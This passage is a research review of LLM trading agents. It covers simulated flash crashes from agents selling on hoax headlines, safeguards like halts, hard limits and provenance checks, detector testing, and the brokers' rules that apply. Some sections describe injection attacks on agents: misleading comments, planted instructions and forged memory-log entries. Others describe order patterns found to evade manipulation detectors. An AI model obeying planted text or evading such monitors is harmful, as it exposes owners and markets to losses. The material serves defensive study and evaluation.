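Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and 307 of those replies stated that the item needed confirmation. This caution seems sensible, but Luna usually sold on the SEC report, which had no source. The difference may be because an explosion in Washington concerns the whole market, while an accounting investigation concerns the company whose shares the account holds.

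A model can also appear to use judgement when it is recalling a known hoax. When the Associated Press tweet kept Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and 98 of the 116 replies in which it didn't sell mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Changing only the name raised the share of decisions to sell to 96%. A test that uses famous hoaxes word for word can therefore make a model look far more resistant than it would be to a new hoax.

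### How the simulated market sets a price

The simulated market trades one stock for one hour, in steps of one second. The stock's true value stays at $100, so any lower price is a mispricing. Each second, the price changes according to a simple rule:

new price = old price + λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

Here λ is the price impact, the amount by which trading one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise fivefold when the price has been volatile over the past minute. This mimics the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when buyers and sellers became scarcer as volatility rose. US share prices fell by about 9% in that crash and recovered within the hour.

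Value traders pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar of mispricing they buy 80 shares per second, or sell 80 if the price is too high. A steady wave of selling therefore stops pushing the price down once the value traders are buying as fast as everyone else is selling:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

For example, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, which gives a price drop of about $2.50. In the simulation, it lowered the price by 2.6%.

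Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the decision time that Wang and Saxena measured for *TradingAgents*. The agents decide at staggered times, so their orders arrive throughout the cycle. At each turn, an agent buys or sells with the probability measured for its model in a similar situation. When it sells, it places one order for its whole position.

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5% below the true value, and a severe one as a fall to at least 10% below. They ran each main setting 50 times with the same 50 patterns of random noise, so that differences between settings came from the agents and the controls.

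### When agents cause or deepen a crash

Without any agents in the market, the invented SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, regardless of which of the three models the agents followed.

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, until orders began to arrive. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. In such runs, the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below the true value. The investors lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, although nothing had happened to the company. An attacker who had bet against the stock would have profited.

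Most of this damage comes from how fast the agents sell. Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, the same number that the selling program sells in the example above. The program spreads its sales over ten minutes and lowers the price by 2.6%. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents, so nearly all the shares are sold within one four-minute cycle, at about 470 shares per second. At that rate, the rough formula gives a fall of almost 6%.

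The simulated fall was even deeper, averaging 9.6%, because whole-position orders sometimes arrive in clusters and the price impact grows once the price starts to swing. With 200 agents, that extra push causes the crash. The formula alone gives a fall of only about 3%, and none of the 200-agent runs crashed when Wang and Saxena kept the price impact constant.

The real hoaxes had similar effects. The Emulex press release crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents of any of the three models. The Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report crashed it in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect on a market of Luna agents.

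DeepSeek agents can also turn ordinary selling into a crash without any attacker. When the ten-minute selling program pushed the price down, the agents began to lose money and sold too. This caused a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, and it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58% of runs.

Wang and Saxena also simulated a much larger outside sale, of 220,000 shares in five minutes. The sale alone lowered the price by 9.2%. The fall reached 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and 23.7% with 800. With 800 Gemini agents, it was 11.6%. Luna agents made no difference because they don't trade on prices.

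Each probability in the simulation comes from only nine answers by a model, so Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random 30 times and reran the market each time. The 17.3% figure changed little, with most results between 15.8% and 18.1%, but the figures for the smaller selling program varied much more. With 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0% to 100%, so this experiment gives almost no information about how often Gemini would turn ordinary selling into a crash.

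### Halts, limits and the exchange pause

Wang and Saxena then added safeguards to the market with 400 agents. An automatic halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for the model. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A corroboration rule lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

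The simulation also included Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Invented headline | Ten-minute selling program | Large outside sale |
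|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The automatic halt worked against all three shocks because it responds to the price, whatever caused the fall. The hard limits were weaker against the headline, and 6% of those runs still crashed, because agents sold on the news before they had lost any money. The limits worked well against falling prices, probably partly because they stop an agent at a 3% loss, the same loss at which DeepSeek sold in the model tests. A looser limit would let more of those sales through.

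Corroboration blocked the headline completely, but only because the simulation assumes that no second source ever repeats it. Corroboration also does not prevent agents from selling in response to prices. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. As expected, that is close to the rate for 200 agents with no check. Adding the automatic halt and hard limits prevented all of those crashes.

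The exchange never paused trading in the 300 runs with the invented headline or the 1,500 with the real hoaxes. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average and the band fall along with the price. Investors with DeepSeek agents still lost 4.8% of their holdings. During the large outside sale, trading paused twice per run. The pauses limited the fall in price but didn't remove the agents' contribution to it.

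An automatic halt can also stop trading when nothing is wrong. It triggers when the price moves within a minute by three standard deviations of its normal one-minute change, or around 20 cents under the simulation's noise settings. Two agents that each sell 300 shares within a minute can move the price that far. In an hour without any shock, trading halted an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents would be unable to place orders for about 24 minutes of the hour.

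Raising the trigger to five standard deviations reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the hard limits, the looser trigger still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. The position cap also had a drawback. Because every agent started with 300 shares, a 300-share cap blocked all additional purchases and reduced the Gemini agents' trading by more than half. With a 600-share cap, their trading returned to normal.

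### Why a stop-loss can deepen a crash

A hard limit and a stop-loss can use the same threshold and have opposite effects on the market. When an agent reaches a 3% loss, a hard limit stops it from trading, so it keeps its shares, while a stop-loss sells them. That sale lowers the price, which pushes other accounts past their own thresholds, and their sales lower the price further.

When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading stop with a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. This can happen because, under the price rule, if 400 agents each sell 300 shares at nearly the same moment, the price drops by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, even before the price impact starts to rise. The automatic halt didn't help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. All 150 runs with the large outside sale ended in collapse.

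A real stock would probably not lose half its value this way, because other buyers would step in and brokers and exchanges have their own controls. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A stop-loss is still a sensible way for a single owner to limit a loss, and it harms the market only when many accounts hold the same stock with similar thresholds.

A limit that only stops trading could trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents' selling pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the automatic halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the true value fell only once, and the test lasted an hour. If a company's value kept falling for a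 week, an owner whose agent had stopped trading would have to decide whether to sell.

### Changing the assumptions

The results depend on how quickly the agents' orders arrive compared with how quickly other traders can absorb them. Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time, using DeepSeek's decisions except where they mixed the three models:

| Setting | Headline: runs that crash with 200 agents | Headline: runs that crash with 400 agents | Large outside sale: fall without agents | Large outside sale: fall with 400 agents |
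|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Half the value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice the value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decision cycles from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
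| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

Faster agents made the outside crash much worse, which complicates the earlier concern about agents that take minutes to react. An owner whose agent sells first may get a better price, but if every agent speeds up, the same shares reach the market in less time. The automatic halt and hard limits also removed this effect, so the halt needs to act quickly even when the model is slow.

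Varying the decision cycle protected the market most. Real agents run on different software and schedules, so their orders would be more spread out than in the original setting. With cycles between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) hypothesises that moderate differences in timing would delay synchronised selling without removing the instability behind it. In this simulation, varied timing also raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash.

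Splitting each sale has a similar effect. When 200 agents each sold in two equal orders during one cycle, the market crashed in 13% to 17% of runs, and with four orders it never crashed. With 400 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, however the agents split their orders.

Wang and Saxena also gave the models five types of investor to trade for: a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader (who follows recent price moves), a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. The saver and the value investor often held after the headline, which made crashes rare with 200 DeepSeek agents. But the momentum traders sold when prices fell, so with 400 Luna agents the ten-minute selling program caused a crash in every run, compared with none under the original prompt.

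The number of agents needed for a crash also grows roughly in proportion to market depth. In every run, 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 accounts hold $30,000 each of the same stock and follow the same model's decisions. If the typical holding were $3,000, it would take about ten times as many accounts to sell the same number of shares.

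A further check by Wang and Saxena supports the use of recorded probabilities. For the ten minutes after the headline, Luna made a new decision for every agent, based on prices that the other agents had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, matching the simulation based on recorded answers.

### How similar are the models' decisions?

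Mixing the three models hardly reduced crashes after the headline, but it reduced the outside fall from 17.3% to 12.8%. This is because the models respond similarly to bad news but differently to falling prices.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of agreement directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and fair value. They then checked whether the rest, such as a reaction to recent trends or analysts' views, moved in the same direction across models.

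This matters because independent errors cancel out in a crowd and shared ones don't. If σ² is the variance of one agent's remaining behaviour, *N* the number of agents and ρ the average correlation between them, the variance of the crowd's average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces only the first term. Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would reduce the variance by only about half. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result by Begin and colleagues, who found that ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

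Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models were more alike, while models from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. The evidence for both findings is weak. The seven models form 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in six of them. Very few pairs came from the same company, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if their underlying tendencies were the same.

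Similar behaviour can help a market when the information is good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where agents saw an estimate of the stock's fair value. As they gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, the price stayed closer to fair value. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices, their own position and sometimes a headline, so they had little reason to buy when the stock became cheap. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because they can study a company's accounts but aren't told the stock's fair value.

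Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language-model agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. When the agents received mixed, generic comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading comments, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

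The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the attack was partly prompt injection and partly information injection. Every agent saw unanimous comments in every round, which is much more intense than one false headline. The study also ran each condition only three times. The result therefore shows that a shared false belief can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but not how much misinformation it takes.

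Apte's *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (2026) tested agents under stress in a model of how orders become trades. According to Wang and Saxena, it found that shared prompts concentrated the agents' actions. Consistent with this, changing one sentence of the prompt in their own test with five types of investor was enough to make some agents hold while others sold. An owner who changes the language model but copies a popular prompt may therefore gain less independence than expected.

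Tests of single agents can miss the effects of herding. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse a trader that follows the herd and sells a fixed fraction of its full position after each bad period. If the fraction is a quarter, the trader is out of the market after at most four bad periods, so its own record shows only short episodes of stress. In the same model, more herding makes stress in the market as a whole last longer, so an agent that looks well protected in a backtest can still contribute to a longer crisis.

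### What a simulated market leaves out

Xia and colleagues call flash crashes and correlated signals from similar agents "mechanistically plausible". The simulations support that description because they show that the measured decisions are enough to cause a crash under stated conditions, though they can't show how often those conditions occur.

Several simplifications probably make the simulated crashes too severe. In the simulations, no company denies the false report, whereas the Associated Press disowned its tweet within minutes in 2013. Every simulated agent also holds the same stock and can sell without approval. In practice, many owners have to approve each trade their agent proposes, and some would answer after an hour or not at all, which would spread out the orders much more than the varied decision cycles did.

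Other omissions could make the simulated effects too mild. The value traders keep buying however far the price falls, whereas real buyers may run out of money or wait until they understand what has happened. The simulation also contains only one stock, so losses can't force an investor to sell other holdings. Ross and colleagues note that links between assets, changes in liquidity and traders who adapt could amplify or dampen the effects they found.

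The agent counts are the result least likely to apply to other stocks, because they describe a thinly traded one. Wang and Saxena suggest finding the number for a real stock by fitting a more detailed market simulator to its order book (the list of waiting buy and sell orders). Even then, somebody would need to know how many agents hold the stock, how much each one owns and how many read the same news, and brokers have most of that information.

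## Safeguards and the evidence for them

In the simulated market, automatic halts and hard limits prevented the crashes that the agents would otherwise have caused. An individual owner can use the same safeguards, and others that apply before the agent decides. Two hypothetical orders show what each safeguard can do.

An agent manages $50,000 in its own account, and its owner allows no order above $5,000. In one case, the agent reads genuine news and means to buy 90 shares at $50, but it sends an order for 900 shares, which would cost $45,000 and exceeds the limit. In another, the agent reads a false report that a company has won a large contract and buys 90 shares for $4,500, which is within the limit. The company then denies the report, the price drops to $46, and the account loses $360.

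| Safeguard | 900 shares by mistake | 90 shares on a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Lets it through, because the news is genuine | Stops it if the source is unknown or forged |
| Corroboration | Lets it through | Stops it unless a second source repeats the report |
| Separating instructions from data | Lets it through | Lets it through, because the report gives no instructions |
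| Check before writing to memory | Lets it through | Lets it through, but may protect later trades |
| Restricted tools and accounts | Let it through, because the account has enough cash | Let it through |
| Human approval | Probably stops it if the screen shows the cost | Stops it only if the owner checks the report |
| Hard limit | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Automatic halt | Lets it through in a calm market | Lets it through in a calm market |
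| Monitoring with a kill switch | Probably reacts after the purchase | Probably sees nothing unusual |

### Checking what the agent reads

A provenance check labels each item with its origin, its time and whether the source has been authenticated. Stronger versions use digitally signed news feeds or files that carry a verifiable record of their origin. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* points out that these methods limit who can write to the agent but don't check the content. Wang and Saxena expect that checking only the source label would have let through all four real hoaxes in their simulation.

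Checking a story against a second source can show that it is false even when it comes from a genuine account, as long as the second source is independent. Ten websites may repeat one press release within minutes, so the software has to trace each report to its origin. In the simulation with 800 agents, at least 80% of runs still crashed when the check failed for a random quarter of the agents.

Waiting for a second source also costs money when the news is true. Suppose the contract is real and the price reaches $52 before another outlet confirms it. The agent then pays $180 more for its 90 shares. If the report had been false, waiting would have saved $360. At those prices, waiting pays off only if more than a third of such reports are false. Most financial news is presumably true, so it makes sense to require a second source only for riskier items. Wang and Saxena suggest stricter confirmation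 outside normal trading hours, when few people are trading, and more trust in structured official feeds than in social media.

Software can check some numbers without a second news source. The options study recommends that agents calculate implied volatility from quoted option prices and discard any figure in a text that differs too much from the result. Only three of the 26 systems it graded make this calculation. The method fails if the quoted prices are also false, and it can't establish whether a company has won a contract.

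Planted instructions require a different defence that separates instructions from data. A research design called CaMeL prevents retrieved text from changing the sequence of steps a program follows. Another technique, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the owner's instructions. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. None of the 26 systems enforces this separation outside the model, and five rely on instructions in the prompt.

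A separation strict enough to block the false contract report as well would also block genuine news.

Checking information before an agent saves it to memory limits how long a false report can do harm. Wang and Saxena recommend that software save only trusted observations that agree with the market, hold doubtful ones in temporary storage, and never accept a lasting instruction because of a single event. Four of the seven academic code releases they audited save memories to disk and reuse them without validation. In one of these, *TradingAgents*, the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries in the log of past decisions, so planted text could create a record of a decision the agent never made.

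A memory check would come too late to prevent the $4,500 purchase, but it could keep the false report from affecting next month's trades. It would also delay genuine lessons from reaching the agent. Agreement with the market is a weak test because the price will rise if enough other agents buy on the same false report.

### Restricting what the agent can do

An analyst agent needs to read news and prices but doesn't need to send orders. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend giving order tools only to the agent that executes trades. These tools would have a fixed format and a limit on how often the agent can use them. Unusually large or urgent orders would need two separate signals.

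Tools that run code need a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. Two of the audited releases run model-written code directly on the operator's machine. A planted headline could therefore do far more damage there than a bad trade would.

A dedicated account keeps the owner's other savings out of the agent's reach. It protects less if the agent can borrow, so the options study recommends that the spending cap include borrowed money. It also recommends that brokers give each agent its own options permission, separate from the owner's. A permission that excluded selling uncovered options would remove the risk of unlimited loss at six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents. Customers with a good reason to sell uncovered options would have to place those orders themselves.

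Human approval probably works well on the 900-share order, since $45,000 is easy to notice, but the order based on false news looks normal. Requiring approval also delays every order until the owner responds.

A hard limit stops the 900-share order more reliably. Code between the model and the broker multiplies 900 by $50 and rejects the order because the total exceeds $5,000. This check works equally well whether the cause is a calculation error, a planted instruction or a false memory. Wang and Saxena recommend separate loss limits for each stock, each sector and each day, based on the broker's or exchange's data rather than on anything the model has read.

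The code also has to cap the total position, because if it only checks each order separately, the agent can still spend $45,000 through ten orders of 90 shares. These caps may not be enough for options, since four of the 13 systems that can incur unlimited losses already cap the size of orders. The options study recommends calculating the maximum loss for the whole order and for each part, because a spread loses its protection if only the sold option trades or if the protective one closes first.

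Hard limits don't prevent the $360 loss on the false report, but they can stop the agent from repeating it indefinitely. If the owner allows $1,000 of losses per month, the agent has to stop after the third such trade.

### Halts, monitoring and recovery

Wang and Saxena suggest halting trading automatically after a sharp price move, a sudden widening of the gap between buying and selling prices, or a jump in volatility. Separate code would then block new orders and cancel non-essential pending ones. Restarting should require calmer conditions than those that triggered the halt, so that trading doesn't stop and start with every fluctuation.

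In the simulation, only price falls triggered the halt, so it would not have stopped agents from rushing to buy on false good news. A trigger that also responded to sharp rises could stop them, but it would probably cause more false halts, and some simulated agents already faced more than two an hour when the market was calm.

Monitoring checks for changes in an agent's behaviour, such as trades in an unfamiliar type of asset or more frequent orders. A kill switch then withdraws the agent's authority to trade. It mainly prevents further orders, because the first bad one has usually gone through by then. The owner still has to decide what to do with the shares the agent has bought. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure for brokers could differ.

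Wang and Saxena recommend saving an agent's memory and replaying the day with clean data before it resumes trading, to identify which inputs were false. The agent would then restart with less borrowing and stricter confirmation requirements. Of their recommendations, the simulation tested only corroboration, hard limits and the automatic halt.

### Order gates and conduct reminders in 1,680 sessions

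*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measures both what order checks prevent and how many legitimate trades they block. It distinguishes a gate, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, from a detector, which examines orders afterwards and raises an alert.

The simulated market has one stock and one agent, and software places the other orders. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in 12-minute sessions and made one decision per minute. Haiku ran in 1,440 sessions and Sonnet in 240. In half of the sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots (units of stock) as cheaply as possible. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices.

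The basic gate rejected orders that were large compared with the usual quantity at the best prices, that placed the agent's offers at more than two prices on one side, or that would have traded with the agent's own waiting orders. A stricter gate also capped the total quantity on each side.

The detectors checked for order patterns typical of spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel to mislead others, and for self-matches, in which an account buys from itself. In some sessions, the prompt also included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

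The buying task produced no alerts, and every alert in market making was a self-match:

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Stricter | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, reminder | Stricter | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
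| Haiku, task only | Stricter | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, reminder | Stricter | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The stricter gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Only 16 of its 89 rejections prevented self-matches, while 63 came from the limit on the number of prices. A gate that checked only for self-matches would probably have removed the alerts with a smaller reduction in two-sided trading, but the study didn't test one.

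The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable drop in trading. Haiku had almost no alerts even without the reminder, which reduced its trading by 2.8 lots per session. An owner who switches models therefore needs to test such a reminder again.

The size of Haiku's loss is somewhat uncertain because Nandi and colleagues left sessions with unreadable replies out of their comparisons, which may have biased the result. Haiku gave at least one such reply in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with four of 360 without it.

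### Why zero alerts do not prove compliance

The gates rejected every order that would have caused a self-match, so the detector's alerts fell to zero. This drop doesn't show that either model had become more careful.

The same can happen with order sizes. Let *d* be the usual quantity at the best prices. Suppose the gate never allows more than 2*d* on one side of the market, while the detector raises an alert only at 3*d*. The agent's waiting orders can shrink as they trade or the agent cancels them, but they can't grow, so the detector never raises an alert, however the agent behaves and however accurate the detector is.

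A detector can also miss the behaviour it is meant to find. In a scripted test, a program split a large display of orders into six smaller ones at the same price. Detectors that looked for single large orders, or for orders at several prices, flagged none of the 40 runs, while a detector that added the orders together flagged all of them.

Nandi and colleagues then used search software to find order patterns that profited from moving the price without raising an alert. The rule-based detectors flagged none of the 2,400 new sessions used to test these patterns. A detector trained on similar patterns flagged all of them, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate high-volume market maker. It may be less accurate on patterns unlike those in its training data.

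The search found a gap in detection, but the patterns lost money overall, and moving the price only reduced the losses. When the researchers ran patterns developed in the calm simulated market on real price movements without a gate, the patterns raised alerts in more than half of the test periods. A new search on real prices reduced the alerts to three or four in 30 periods.

The purchase based on the false contract report would raise none of these alerts, because it is a single order of ordinary size that the agent intends to complete. The detectors flag suspicious trading patterns but receive no information about why an agent trades.

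The evidence also comes from only two models by one company, and the researchers designed both the test market and the detectors. Nandi and colleagues say that their results do not establish legal compliance or accuracy in real markets.

### Requiring a formal proof for each order

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes that every order require a mathematical proof that it follows the rules. The design uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

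A compliance officer first writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic, translates it into Lean. When the agent proposes an order, software intercepts it and turns it into a claim that the order satisfies every stored rule. The order goes ahead only if Lean can verify the claim. With the $5,000 limit, the two invented orders would lead to these checks:

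900 × $50 ≤ $5,000 is false, so the software blocks the order.

90 × $50 ≤ $5,000 is true, so the software lets the order through.

The second order has a valid proof even though the contract doesn't exist, because no rule requires the news to be true.

An ordinary line of code would give the same two answers. Formal proof could be more useful when many rules interact. For example, Amazon Web Services used Lean to prove that in Cedar, its language for access permissions, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it.

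Rashie presents a design and a three-stage plan but reports no experiment on trading agents. The paper's figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, so it doesn't show how long checking trading rules would take. In the first stage of the plan, the system would check orders only after the fact, and people would compare its judgements with their own. One purpose of this stage is to measure how often the translation goes wrong, which is still unknown.

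Rashie acknowledges that translation is the main weakness. Lean can prove that an order satisfies the translated rule, but not that the translation matches what the compliance officer meant. If the translation equates "available daily capital" with the firm's total capital, every proof will be valid but the limit will be too high. An attacker might also plant text to cause such an error. Rashie proposes reducing this risk by linking each financial term to a fixed symbol and removing outside text before translation.

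False account data would cause a similar problem. The agent that lost 61% in *TradeTrap* kept selling because an interface always showed the same holding. A rule against selling more shares than the account owns would have allowed each sale if it had relied on that interface. The paper's claim that firms could become "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" therefore goes far beyond its evidence.

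### Who is responsible under existing rules

Some of these safeguards are already legal duties for firms, but not for retail customers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar system. They must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to limit financial exposure, including when they give customers such access. According to Rashie, the controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous because of their price or size.

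Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reproduces the rule's text, which defines market access mainly as access that comes from being a member of an exchange or a subscriber to a trading system. An ordinary retail customer is neither, so the duty falls on the firm that uses its access to send the order to the market. That firm may not be the customer's broker, because brokers send most retail options orders to a few large wholesalers.

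A broker may give a client control over some of these checks only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* summarises this guidance, which SEC staff issued in 2014. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes the answers as staff views, not rules.

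According to FINRA's *Market Access*, a page from the body that oversees US brokers, the rule requires firms to avoid endangering their own finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading or the stability of the financial system. It isn't meant to protect customers from mistakes they can afford. Both invented orders could pass controls designed to meet the rule, because the customer has enough cash for 900 shares and $45,000 is not an unusual order for a large broker, so the owner still needs the $5,000 limit.

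Rashie argues that a language model used as a safety filter can't satisfy SEC Rule 15c3-5 because it might let a bad order through. But the SEC's wording only requires controls to be reasonably designed. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a firm's controls will work. In 2012, two years after the SEC adopted it, a faulty algorithm cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

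The European Union's RTS 6 applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. According to Wang and Saxena, it requires checks before an order enters the market and a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Nandi and colleagues note that it also covers testing methods, surveillance and the replay of order data. A private customer isn't an investment firm, but it is less clear how these duties apply to a broker that receives orders from a customer's agent but doesn't run the agent.

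Wang and Saxena also reviewed published academic designs and concluded that these fall below the standard required of ordinary trading algorithms. This is a useful warning to anyone who connects one of these designs to a broker, although the legal duties apply to firms that trade or provide access, not to research code.

FINRA also requires brokers to supervise their business, and it said in 2024 that existing obligations apply to generative AI. Its 2026 oversight report takes the same position, according to Rashie. Firms that use such tools must supervise them as rigorously as other systems. This duty clearly covers a broker's own agent, such as one offered inside its app, but it's harder to apply to software that a customer chose and runs independently.

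Other public bodies have focused on what many agents might do together. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by trading agents at registered brokers. A credit limit for each customer doesn't directly address the risk from many agents acting together, because hundreds of small orders can each be within their limits.

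### Rules outside the model and their costs

The main argument for rules outside the model is that an attacker can't change them by planting text. For example, code that checks a $45,000 order against a $5,000 limit doesn't use news text as input.

An order is also easier to judge than the text behind it. According to the options study, software can calculate an order's worst loss at expiry exactly.

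How much these rules interfere with trading depends on how tight they are. Nandi and colleagues tested this with scripted traders. A cap at twice the usual quantity had almost no effect on programs that bought or sold a fixed amount over time. Halving the cap reduced the share of that amount that one program completed by 20 percentage points, and it shut out large market makers almost entirely.

The looser cap cut a patient market maker's trading volume by 31%, with no detectable change in its profit.

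False halts also affect some owners more than others. Someone whose agent trades once a day loses little from a ten-minute pause, but a market maker, or an owner trying to sell while a company's value is actually falling, could lose much more.

Rules can also miss a harmful case, such as the ten smaller orders or the rush to buy. Some rules appear in a system's description but not in its code. The paper on QuantAgent, one of the academic designs that Wang and Saxena audited, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither.

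Relying on the model instead wouldn't close these gaps, but testing can reveal them before real money is at stake. The options study recommends that builders run known types of manipulation through an agent's own order path with simulated money, then publish the worst loss each resulting order could cause. None of its 26 systems has a documented full test of this kind. A test with the two invented orders would show that the $5,000 limit works and that the false report still gets through. The owner could then decide whether $4,500 is too much to risk on an unconfirmed story.
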